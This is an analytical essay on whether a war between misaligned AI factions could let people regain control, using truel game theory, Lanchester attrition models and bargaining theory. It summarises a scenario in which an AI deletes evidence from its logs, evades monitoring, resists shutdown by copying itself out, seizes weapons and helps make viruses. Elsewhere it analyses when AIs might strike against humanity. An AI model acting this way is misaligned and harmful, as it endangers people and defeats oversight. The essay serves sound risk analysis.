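# Whether a war between AI factions would let people regain control

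## The argument and the four conditions it needs

Many AI risk researchers worry that AI systems could one day hold most of the world's power and use it for ends that people did not choose. Most descriptions of such a takeover put AI systems on one side and humanity on the other, but the AI systems might instead fight each other. Such a war could destroy so many of their computers, power stations and factories that the surviving people, or an AI working for them, could regain control.

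A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals conflict with what people want from it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt uses the term more strictly, for an AI that egregiously goes against its developer's intentions and that no other group of people controls. An aligned AI acts for people and accepts their authority, including their authority to correct it or switch it off. An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act together for their own goals and have hardware, energy and possibly weapons. It could be a million copies of one model or an alliance of several models. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems.

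The third party, here people or an aligned AI, is weaker than the warring factions and belongs to none of them. Mutual exhaustion occurs when war leaves every faction too weak to dominate the third party. The window is the time from then until a faction has rebuilt enough to dominate again.

### The case for a window

Two AI factions at war would use up drones, ammunition and machines on each other, and each would have good reason to attack the other's compute and electricity supply, which an AI faction can least do without. Compute sits in large fixed buildings, and the strikes on data centres in 2026 showed that an attacker can reach them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems that revealed hostile plans too early would be vulnerable, because people could drastically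 cut the number of AIs by attacking the few areas that hold most of the servers. A rival faction could do the same, probably with better weapons.

A party that stays out of the war loses much less than those fighting it, so its relative strength grows while it waits. States have deliberately exploited this. John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* includes two such policies among the ways great powers shift the balance in their favour. In "bait and bleed", a state provokes two rivals into a long war and stays out of it, while in "bloodletting" it works to prolong a war that its rivals have already started. Much weaker parties have benefited too. Arab armies overran Persia and much of the Byzantine Empire soon after those two powers had exhausted each other in war, and Poland regained its independence in 1918, when all three of the empires that had divided it collapsed.

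Even before the factions are exhausted, each has a motive to stop any other from winning outright, since the winner would destroy the rest. The weaker factions might therefore help people defeat the strongest, or at least not interfere. AI factions are also more vulnerable than people to losing power, because every AI system stops without electricity, whereas humanity lived without it for nearly all of its history.

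### The animal analogy and the opposing view

The question came up in the comments under Karnofsky's essay, which argued that AI systems would not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat them. On his assumptions, the compute used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and the copies could earn money, buy more hardware and multiply. He also considered the objection that a balance of power would protect everyone if many companies and governments had AI. He answered that it would not help if the AIs had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

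That answer depends on AIs being willing to coordinate, which one reader questioned. If powerful AIs are extreme optimisers, the reader suggested, even a very small difference between their goals might break their cooperation. The reader mostly doubted that people could take advantage if several such AIs with competing goals appeared at about the same time. Human wars may eventually benefit some animals and yet leave humans with most of the power to shape the world, so the reader thought a war between powerful AIs would still be a bad outcome. The one exception the reader allowed was fierce competition at an early stage, before any AI dominated the others, which might give people time to react. Karnofsky replied that these matters were outside the scope of his essay. He thought it unclear whether AIs would share many goals or would coordinate more easily with each other than with people,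 but he considered both reasonably likely if developers built them all in highly similar ways.

The analogy is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Deer may flourish on an abandoned battlefield, but they still cannot run the country, because they cannot organise, plan or use what the armies leave behind. War can close a gap in numbers, weapons and machines, but not a gap in those abilities. Whether a war would let people regain control therefore depends largely on what the AI factions' advantage consists of. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs have roughly human abilities and win by outnumbering people, and bombs can reduce that advantage. He also summarises an older scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI invents weapons and strategies that people could not think of. A faction like that might keep its advantage with a single surviving data centre,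 and people would then be much nearer to the position of the deer.

Opponents of the argument can also go beyond analogy and point to ways in which people are more vulnerable than AIs. The power stations that supply data centres also supply water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated warehouses, so attacking a faction's electricity would also harm the people nearby. People need food, clean water and some warmth without long interruption, while a copy of an AI can be stored on a disk for years and lose nothing. Earlier generations lived without electricity, but there were far fewer of them, and they had farms and skills suited to it. People would also recover more slowly, since it takes some twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but only minutes or hours to start another copy of a model once a chip is free to run it.

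Greenblatt gives reasons to think that a contest among several AIs would be worse for people than a takeover by one. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, around 50% of people now alive would die, in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the figures concern takeovers in general rather than wars between factions. His reasoning applies to such wars better than his numbers do. He estimates that a secure AI could keep people alive using less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually have, so even slight concern for people might be enough. But AIs racing each other to expand their industry might not spare people, because any that paused to do so could lose ground to the others. Having more rogue AIs also makes it more likely that one of them would gain from mass death, for instance by releasing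 a pandemic. And an AI without total dominance has more reason to kill people, since they still threaten it a little.

If mutual exhaustion would make people a serious threat to the factions again, as the hopeful view claims, then a faction that sees this coming has a motive to remove the threat while it still can.

### What exhaustion means

The factions' exhaustion helps people only if it raises the ratio of people's strength to that of the strongest surviving faction. A war could destroy nine tenths of everything the factions own and still leave people no better placed than before, if it also destroyed nine tenths of what people have.

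Suppose that two factions, A and B, each begin with a strength of 100 and that people begin with 10. The numbers are invented and combine many different things into a single scale, but they show how the ratio changes.

| Outcome | Faction A | Faction B | People | People compared with the strongest faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Factions ruin each other, people lose a fifth | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
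| The war ruins everyone equally | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A wins and loses only a fifth | 80 | 0 | 8 | 0.1 |

If people lose a fraction *h* of their strength and the strongest surviving faction loses a fraction *f* of its own, the war multiplies the ratio of people's strength to that faction's by (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*). People gain only when *h* is smaller than *f*. In the one favourable row, people lose 20% while each faction loses 95%, so the ratio rises sixteenfold.

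Even in that case, people have only a small advantage. With a strength of 8, they are stronger than either faction at 5 but weaker than both together at 10, so a truce between the factions would undo the gain. The advantage is also temporary. If faction A doubled its strength every year while people's strength grew 10% a year, A would overtake them after a little more than nine months.

### The four conditions

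The argument needs four things to be true at once:

1. Fight: the factions go to war instead of settling.
2. Parity: neither faction wins cheaply.
3. Survival: the third party keeps enough capacity to act.
4. Timing: the third party acts before the factions rebuild.

People can exploit a war between AI factions only if the factions fight, and they have reasons not to. War destroys part of what the rivals are fighting over, so if they agree on their chances of winning, both could do better by dividing it roughly in proportion to those chances. Two AIs might go further and agree to pursue some blend of their goals. Such bargains fail when one side bluffs about its strength, or when neither can trust the other to keep its word after the balance of power shifts. The second problem would be severe for AIs whose abilities are growing fast. But AIs might be better than governments at inspecting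 each other and proving what they intend. In an old fable, a lion and a boar fighting over a spring notice vultures waiting to eat the loser, and they make peace. People who are visibly waiting to profit from a war would likewise give the factions another reason to settle.

Whom the factions attack first matters as much as whether they fight each other. If they cooperate until they have disposed of humanity and only then turn on each other, they may exhaust themselves completely without helping anyone. Rivals can cooperate against others, as the European powers did when they divided most of Africa among themselves despite having fought one another for centuries.

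Parity fails when one faction is much stronger or makes an effective first strike. The winner then comes out of the war nearly intact, perhaps with the loser's surviving data centres, and people face a single dominant faction instead of two rivals. That could be worse for them than no war, because the rivalry had been giving them some room to act. Simple models of three-sided fights can show how evenly matched the factions have to be.

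The survival condition requires people to survive with the means to take control back. They would have to find the factions' remaining hardware, reach it, and either destroy or hold it, which takes food, communications, weapons, engineers and some authority that people still obey. If a hundred million hungry people were left in scattered villages, humanity would not be extinct, but it might be unable to do any of this. An aligned AI could supply planning and technical knowledge, but it would also need compute and power, and a faction would have good reason to attack its data centre.

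The argument can fail on timing even if its other conditions hold. If the factions need ten years to replace their chips, a population battered by the war has time to organise, but if they need only six months, people may still be burying the dead when the factions recover. A faction also does not have to recover fully, because it needs only enough strength to dominate people whom the war has weakened too.

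Since all four conditions must hold, moderate doubt about each one leaves much more doubt about the whole argument. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. At 50% each, they would all hold about 6% of the time. But they are not independent, and some make others less likely. A long, even war is the most likely to exhaust all the factions, but it is also the most dangerous for the people living through it. Damage that keeps the factions weak for years, such as the loss of power grids and chip factories, also deprives people of things they need to recover.

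### How things stand in late 2026

None of this describes the present, because AI systems in October 2026 depend on chips, power stations and factories that people build, staff and repair. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She writes that the AIs would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres to put them in. She says that they clearly lack these abilities today.

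In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on people. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

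The argument is in one way strongest while AI factions still depend on millions of human workers. A war that killed those workers would badly damage the factions, and they could not rebuild quickly afterwards. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. But while the factions need them, people could also simply stop working instead of waiting for a war. Cotra cautions that this dependence does not guarantee human control. AI systems might take over and stay firmly in control while people still did the essential physical work, and once they needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

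## Three-sided fights in two simple models

Two models from game theory and military analysis bear on the parity condition and on timing. In a truel, a duel between three people, the weakest shooter can be the most likely to survive. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two armies wear each other down. With these, we can calculate how evenly matched two factions must be before a weaker third party can beat the winner.

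### The truel

The economist Martin Shubik, who coined the word "truel" for a three-person duel, argued that a weaker country can benefit from sitting in the middle of a conflict between two stronger ones (recounted in Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev 2024, *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*). The mathematician D. Marc Kilgour and the political scientist Steven Brams analyzed many versions of the game in their 1997 article "The Truel".

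In one well-known version, a weak shooter hits 1/3 of the time, a middle shooter hits 2/3 of the time, and a sure shot never misses. They take turns firing in that order until one is left. Each knows the others' accuracy, may miss on purpose, and wants to be the last one standing.

The solution starts with the duel that remains after one player dies. Suppose the player who fires first hits with chance *x* and the other with chance *y*. The first player wins at once with chance *x*, and if both miss, the duel starts over. The first player's chance of winning, *f*, therefore satisfies *f* = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*f*, which gives *f* = *x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*). Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* uses this formula. If the weak shooter fires first, its chance of winning is 3/7 against the middle shooter and 1/3 against the sure shot. If it fires second, its chance is 1/7 against the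 middle shooter and zero against the sure shot.

If the weak shooter begins by missing on purpose, the middle shooter must then fire at the sure shot. Otherwise the sure shot would kill the middle shooter next, because the middle shooter is a more dangerous opponent than the weak one.

- With a chance of 2/3 the middle shooter hits. The weak shooter then fires first in a duel with the middle shooter and wins with a chance of 3/7, which contributes 2/3 × 3/7 = 2/7.
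- With a chance of 1/3 the middle shooter misses and the sure shot kills the middle shooter. The weak shooter then has one shot at the sure shot, which contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The total is 2/7 + 1/9 = 25/63, or about 40%. If the weak shooter instead fires at somebody and misses, play continues in the same way and the chance is still 25/63. A hit lowers that chance, because the surviving opponent fires next.

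| The weak shooter's first move | Chance of winning after a hit | Chance of winning overall |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | no hit possible | 25/63 (40%) |
| Fires at the sure shot | 1/7 | 59/189 (31%) |
| Fires at the middle shooter | 0 | 50/189 (26%) |

With best play, the middle shooter has a 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21 (38%) chance of winning, and the sure shot has a 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 (22%) chance. The worst shooter has the remaining 25/63 (40%).

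The weak shooter's advantage depends heavily on firing first in the final duel. If the survivor fired first instead, the weak shooter's chance of winning would be 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21, or just under 10%. The corresponding timing condition for people facing AI factions is that they act before the surviving faction can turn to them. The truel's survivor shoots as well as before, so the weak shooter gains from having one fewer opponent and from shooting first, not from the survivor's exhaustion.

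The stronger two must also leave the weak shooter alone while they fight each other, and there is some experimental evidence that this can happen. *How Trump Triumphed* (Castanheira, Huck and colleagues, 2020) models a party primary as a truel in which one candidate seems likely to self-destruct, and its laboratory participants aimed their attacks at the others. But the participants were ignoring a rival who looked harmless, and AI factions might not see billions of people that way.

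Changing the rules can remove or reduce the weakest player's advantage. The analysis of the ordinary truel in *Quantum two and three person duels* assumes that each player would rather survive with fewer others. Without that preference, there may be no reason to fire. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) describes Kilgour and Brams's finding that even with unlimited bullets, a truel can end with several survivors because nobody wants to shoot first. Ilinskiy and colleagues constructed an equilibrium in which the two stronger players tacitly collude by holding their fire. Nobody wins anything if all three hold fire, so the weakest has to shoot at someone, and the strongest then has the best chance of surviving. This equilibrium exists only when the stronger two move before the weakest, and the older solution, in which the stronger two shoot at each other, remains possible.

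If chance decides who fires next, the weakest shooter should fire at the strongest instead of missing on purpose. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, Ferguson gives the weakest a 37% chance of winning when the order is random, against 48% when it is fixed. Even in a fixed order, the weakest should stand aside only if its rivals can seriously hurt each other. With accuracies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the middle shooter is too inaccurate to threaten the strongest, and the weakest wins 27.6% of the time by missing on purpose and 28.5% by firing at the strongest. This agrees with the finding in *Distribution of winners in truel games* that the right choice depends on all three accuracies.

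### Stray shots

In the puzzle, a shot aimed at one opponent never hits another. In a war between AI factions, strikes on power stations and ports would also harm the people who depend on them. To model this, suppose each shot between the two stronger shooters also kills the weak shooter with probability *c*.

After the deliberate miss, the weak shooter must first survive the middle shooter's shot, with chance 1 − *c*. If that shot hits the sure shot, the rest is as before. If it misses, the sure shot fires too, and the weak shooter must survive a second time. The weak shooter's chance of winning is therefore

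(1 − *c*)[2/7 + (1 − *c*)/9].

At *c* = 0 the weak shooter's chance is 25/63 again. At *c* = 0.25 it falls to 0.75 × (0.286 + 0.083), or about 28%, while the middle shooter's chance rises to 45% and the sure shot's to 27%. The weak shooter loses its narrow lead over the middle shooter once *c* passes about 2%, and its chance drops below one-third once *c* passes about 13%.

The weak shooter's best opening move is still to miss on purpose as long as *c* is below 4/7. Above that, it does better to fire at the sure shot, because a duel with the middle shooter, even one where it fires second, is safer than standing next to a fight between the other two.

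The formula favors the bystander because the stronger two exchange at most two shots before one dies. In a war with twenty rounds of strikes, each with only a 5% chance of ruining the third party, the third party would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of avoiding ruin, even before fighting anyone. The collateral harm people can tolerate from each round therefore depends on how long the war lasts, and Lanchester's equations show which wars last longest.

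### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester assumed that each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate. If *R* and *G* are the sizes of two forces, and *r* and *g* are the effectiveness of one unit of each, then *R* shrinks at the rate *gG* and *G* shrinks at the rate *rR*. The difference *rR*² − *gG*² therefore stays constant during the battle, because both terms shrink at the same rate. A force's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

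When two equally effective forces of 100 and 80 units fight to the end, the larger has √(100² − 80²) = 60 units left, so it loses only 40 while destroying 80. Against a force of 95, it has about 31 left. A third force of 30 that stayed out of the fight can beat the winner only if the winner has fewer than 30 units left, which means the smaller rival must have started with more than √(100² − 30²), or about 95.4.

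If the third force is only a quarter as effective per unit, its 30 units are as strong as 15 of the winner's, because a force's strength is proportional to its effectiveness per unit and to the square of its numbers. The smaller rival must then have begun with almost 99 units.

| Smaller rival's starting force | Left to the winner, which began with 100 | Third force needed at a quarter of the effectiveness |
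|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 120 |
| 90 | 44 | 87 |
| 95 | 31 | 62 |
| 99 | 14 | 28 |

In the top row, the third party would have to be larger than either faction was before the war. If people start with 10 against factions of about 100, the smaller faction must start above 99.5 for them to win, even if they are as effective per unit as the factions. Losses to the third party during the war also raise this threshold, from 95.4 to 97.1 if a force of 30 loses a fifth of its strength.

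Close wars also take longer. Under the same equations, compared with a war of 100 against 80, a war of 100 against 95 lasts about two thirds longer and a war of 100 against 99 lasts about 2.4 times as long. If the two sides are exactly equal, the war never quite ends. So a war that would exhaust both factions also exposes everyone nearby to strikes for the longest time.

The two rivals need not be as closely matched under Lanchester's other law, the linear one. In its simplest form, each side inflicts losses at a constant rate however many units it has left, so equally effective sides lose units one for one. A force of 100 then has 20 left after beating 80, and a third force of 30 can beat the winner if the smaller rival began above 70. If the third force is only a quarter as effective, the threshold rises to 92.5. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies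 the square law to direct fire and the linear laws to ancient hand-to-hand combat and modern indirect fire. A war of strikes on data centres and power stations fits neither well, because those targets do not shoot back. According to the same paper, simulations based on Lanchester's model often diverge from the recorded course of historical battles. The thresholds are therefore better read as a guide to how sensitive the outcome is than as forecasts.

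### Three armies at once

The third force has so far stayed out of the war, but *Lanchester model for three-way combat* (Kress, Caulkins and colleagues, 2018) covers wars in which all three sides fight, each dividing its fire between the other two. An earlier version of that study (Grass, Kress and colleagues, 2017) examines two rivals that direct 90% of their fire at each other, while a third side, equally effective per unit, chooses how to split its own. From some starting strengths, the third side can win, but only by fighting mainly the stronger rival. From others, it cannot win but decides which rival does, and is called a "king maker" in the paper.

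People in the kingmaker's position would choose their ruler but would not regain control. The choice could still matter a great deal if only one faction meant to keep people alive. If one of the rivals instead turns 90% of its fire on the third side, the third side can win from a narrower range of starting strengths, and the range in which it is kingmaker grows.

Those sides never change how they divide their fire. Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, let every side redivide its fire at any moment, and assumed that each wants to maximise its own surviving force minus its enemies'. The fight then has only two possible outcomes. Either one side can beat all the others combined and destroys them, or all the sides wear each other down to nothing. If all sides are equally effective, a side of 100 facing sides of 80 and 10 destroys both, because 100 is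 more than 90. If the weakest side has 30 instead, no side can beat the other two combined, and all three are wiped out.

This result is discouraging for the argument that a war between AI factions would let people regain control. Whenever one side comes close to being able to beat the other two, both attack it, so a third party that had grown relatively strong while its enemies fought would become their common target. The sides can also decline in constant proportion, so the war destroys a great deal without ever making people stronger relative to the strongest faction. The result still holds with small reinforcements and small accidents, and under the linear law.

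The outcome depends on what the sides want. In an appendix, Kress, Lin and MacKay suppose instead that each side shifts its fire to reduce its own casualties as fast as it can. The two strongest then tend to fight each other while the weakest, as the least immediate threat, often escapes attack, much as in the truel. So whether the factions would attack people depends partly on whether they are thinking about the next exchange or about who will be left at the end. Capable AI systems would presumably look further ahead. Later work, such as *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021), has extended the equations to more armies.

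### What the models leave out

The basic equations contain no reinforcements, and a 2017 preprint of the three-way study by Kress, Caulkins and colleagues also excludes recruitment and coalitions. AI factions with working factories would keep building. Suppose each builds 10 new units in the time a force of 100 would need to destroy 100 enemy units at its opening rate of fire. In the war of 100 against 95, the winner then finishes with about 41 units instead of 31, and a third force of 30 that builds nothing can beat the winner only if the smaller rival began with more than about 98. If the winner also rebuilt after the war, the two rivals would have to start even more evenly matched.

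Real wars also rarely continue until one side has nothing left. If the force of 95 surrendered once it had fallen to 50, the winner would still have 59. Surrender leaves the loser's property intact, so the winner can seize it. A winner left with 31 units after a fight to the end would be back at 50 if it captured and used hardware worth a fifth of its rival's original strength. An AI faction can use captured chips to run more copies of itself, whereas an army that captures tanks still needs crews.

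Both models also leave little room for a deal. Kress, Lin and MacKay, who had the war in Syria in mind, thought that only a political agreement or a strong outside force intervening on behalf of one side could stop such attrition before it ruined every side. Kilgour and Brams list "the fragility of pacts" among their more robust findings about truels, but their shooters cannot divide the prize, whereas rival AI factions could.

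## A 2026 scenario in which rival AIs make a deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario of about 6,000 words in which AIs with conflicting goals twice make a deal instead of fighting. Steven Veld wrote it during a fellowship at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Veld started from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race to build superhuman AI. In one of its endings, OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down, and Agent-4 does not resist. In Veld's version, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back. He kept the original dates but thinks events could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

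### How two misaligned AIs join forces

The scenario centers on three AIs. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than the best humans and has long-term goals that conflict with what OpenBrain wants. Deep-1 is also misaligned and does most of the real work at DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. DeepCent built it from an earlier OpenBrain model that Chinese hackers stole. Elara-3 is aligned and belongs to Elaris Labs, one of OpenBrain's American competitors.

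By September 2027, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its real goals. It could smuggle a copy of itself out of the company, but the copy would have little compute and no powerful allies, so it also lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent, Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades the company's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs agree to something like a corporate merger, in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both form a single organisation that works in every part of DeepCent. Agent-4 gains compute and an ally. Deep-1 gains research ideas that make it far more capable, and DeepCent later renames it Deep-2.

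In this scenario, two AI factions with different goals choose not to fight. Veld thinks each would do best to cooperate while that benefits it, then seize power alone. Neither ever becomes strong enough to do that, so each still needs the other. By this reasoning, the alliance would break when one faction became stronger than the other, and the resulting war would not meet the parity condition even at the start.

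Meanwhile, a whistleblower leaks evidence against Agent-4, and the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and DeepCent freezes its copies too. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. In November it publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the model) wherever it can and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries.

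More than a dozen governments accept, including those of Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Agent-4 gets control of drones and missiles in these countries, sometimes because governments hand over control and sometimes by hacking. It also helps terrorist groups make dangerous viruses. Deep-2 controls much of China's military technology. Neither AI has broken into any country's nuclear command system.

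### The drone strike and the settlement

Even with all this, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. Waiting would lower that chance, because the United States has far more compute and Elara-3 would soon overtake them. So they push for a crisis. On 4 December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm hits a large Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, a kind of attack that actually happened in 2026. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response.

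Elara-3 advises the White House to take the threats seriously, because the AIs behind them do not fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot escalate the conflict enough to cripple the world's defences, so they contact Elara-3 directly and offer a deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about Earth and will leave it alone if they get most of the rest of the universe.

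The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25%, which it will manage for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the Chinese leadership trusts it.

None of the three AIs can rely on the others' promises. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and dispose of the other two, or they might acquire a decisive weapon, though Veld considers that less likely. So they design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and those have to be new chips that can run nothing else. Factories need nearly a year to make them.

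In the meantime, governments sign an arms control treaty that takes effect at the start of 2028. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model. Foreign inspectors are stationed in the few data centres that stay open. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total, and the United States runs a huge surveillance effort to check that Agent-4 is not stockpiling biological weapons. The first new chips arrive in the spring. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

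The White House knows about the division of space, but the other governments know only about the treaty. Decades later, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for the stars, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and a US-led world government settles the quarter of space that people kept.

For a few months in 2028, the AIs run on about a tenth of the world's former compute. According to the argument for a window, a war would cut compute by roughly as much, but the treaty does so with hardly any destruction. People do not use the opportunity. Most leaders do not know it exists, the White House thinks the deal is its only way forward, and all three AIs advise every government to stick to the treaty. The chips are also only switched off, so a faction that broke the agreement could return to full strength far sooner than one that had to build new chips.

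The deal gives three quarters of space to Agent-4 and Deep-2, although they would probably lose an all-out war. Veld explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths and, like most people, would rather have a small share for certain than gamble. Those reasons would have to be strong to justify the terms. If the American side would win 90% of the time, a quarter of space is better than the expected result of a war only if the war would destroy more than 72% of what the winner stood to gain, because 0.9 × 0.28 is about 0.25. The comparison is rough, since the odds are the AIs' own estimate and a failed takeover could still leave the United States in ruins. People might also care so much more about Earth than about distant galaxies that they would hardly mind the split.

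A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* doubted that "ownership" means much in such a world, and asked when control of resources passes from companies to AIs. Another reader answered that this happens when enough military power is aligned to an AI to stop anyone else from taking those resources. If so, the division of space holds only as far as Consensus-1 can enforce it.

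### The war that the scenario leaves out

Veld adds in a note that the deal could just as plausibly collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt their takeover and a world war would follow. He finds it hard to say which outcome is likelier and chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model, so the scenario is weak evidence that such deals hold. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found the move from upheaval to grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out.

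Even that war would not be the kind that could help people regain control. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would be allies, and people would be fighting them from the first day instead of staying out of the way. The two AIs would have a reason to turn on each other only after they had won.

### The case that they must fight

Some people think no such alliance or settlement could last, because the AIs' goals are incompatible. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that wants to fill it with pencils are enemies. Two versions of the same AI are also enemies if the developers changed its goals slightly between them. On this view, every new AI threatens the existing ones as well as people, and an AI that plans a takeover is racing to act before rivals arrive.

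In a simple model, an AI must first beat people and then all its rivals. If the rivals are evenly matched, its overall chance of winning is its chance of beating people divided by the number of contenders. Suppose that it starts alone with a 1% chance of beating people, that this chance doubles each year, and that the number of contenders grows by half each year. After six years it has a 64% chance against people, but there are about eleven contenders, so its overall chance is 5.6%. The overall chance peaks at nearly 7% some months later, when the AI is certain of beating people, and then falls. If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall chance drops from 1% to 0.75% in the first year, so the AI does best to attack immediately, even with only a 1% chance of winning.

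Five outcomes are possible, depending on the growth rates and on how the AIs treat each other.

| Outcome | What the AIs do | What it means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Each waits until more waiting brings no further advantage, then strikes | The AIs defeat people first and fight each other afterwards |
| Desperate attacks | Weak AIs attack at once, before stronger ones appear | People see many failed attacks, though one might succeed |
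| Sabotage | One AI slows the arrival of others, perhaps by staging a limited attack that scares people into restricting new AI | People gain time, and so does the saboteur |
| Alliance | The AIs pool their strength and destroy those that refuse to join | The AIs defeat people together and then fight |
| Pulling down the leader | The others combine against whichever AI is about to win | People can play the AIs off against each other |

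With fast growth or an alliance, the factions may well exhaust each other, but no one is left to take advantage of it. People gain most when the AIs keep weakening whichever faction is ahead. This resembles the attrition model of Kress, Lin and MacKay, in which everyone attacks any side that comes close to beating the others combined. But the AIs would still act together against any plan that endangered all of them, such as shutting down the electricity grid or taking back control from every faction. The rivalry could therefore protect people for a long time, but they could lose that protection as soon as they tried to regain control.

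In one version of the argument about whether an alliance of AIs would hold until people were beaten, two AIs have the following percentage chances of ending up in control, with A's chance first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

A does better by attacking whether B waits (51 instead of 50) or attacks (20 instead of 10). The same is true for B, so both attack and get 20 each, although each would have had 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

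In this example, the chance that neither AI wins is zero if both wait, 39% if only one attacks and 60% if both attack. People therefore do best if the AIs fight early and worst if their alliance lasts.

However, the result depends on a single assumption, that attacking an unsuspecting ally brings 51. If it brought 49, two AIs that trusted each other would both wait, but each would have to be at least 91% sure that the other would wait too. So the claim that alliances between AIs must collapse is too strong, but much of the worry behind it is still justified.

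The pseudonymous A. Nobody, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single AI built to destroy its rivals would end all cooperation, because every other AI would then have to strike first. A. Nobody does not consider that the others might unite against the aggressor. If the argument is right, though, the outcome would be bad for people. The attack would be sudden, and researchers would see only that an advanced AI had stopped working for no obvious reason. The winner would be almost undamaged and would then turn on people, because they could build new rivals. A. Nobody concedes that hidden backups would make it hard to destroy an AI for good.

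### Why rivals usually settle, and when they cannot

Opposed goals don't force a fight, because war harms both sides and that leaves room for a deal. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why wars happen anyway, and Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to AI.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so both sides gain if they avoid war and share out what it would have destroyed. If they are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40 to war.

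The model already assumes that whatever one side gains, the other loses, and an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils are no more opposed than that. An AI that simply wants as many paperclips as possible should value half the universe half as much as the whole, which makes it rather easy to bargain with.

Rivals may still fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win. If A believes it has a 70% chance, B believes A has only a 40% chance, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, then A will demand at least 56% of the prize and B at least 48%, which add up to more than the whole. In general, a deal is impossible if A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. That threshold is 25 percentage points in this example. Each side also has a reason to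 bluff, which makes it harder for the other to correct its estimate.

Goldstein lists many reasons why people and AIs would misjudge each other. Some would not apply between two AIs, such as the difference between bodies and chips, or many people's refusal to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Others would still apply, since AI capabilities are hard to measure, AIs can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and there have been no earlier wars between AIs from which to learn the odds.

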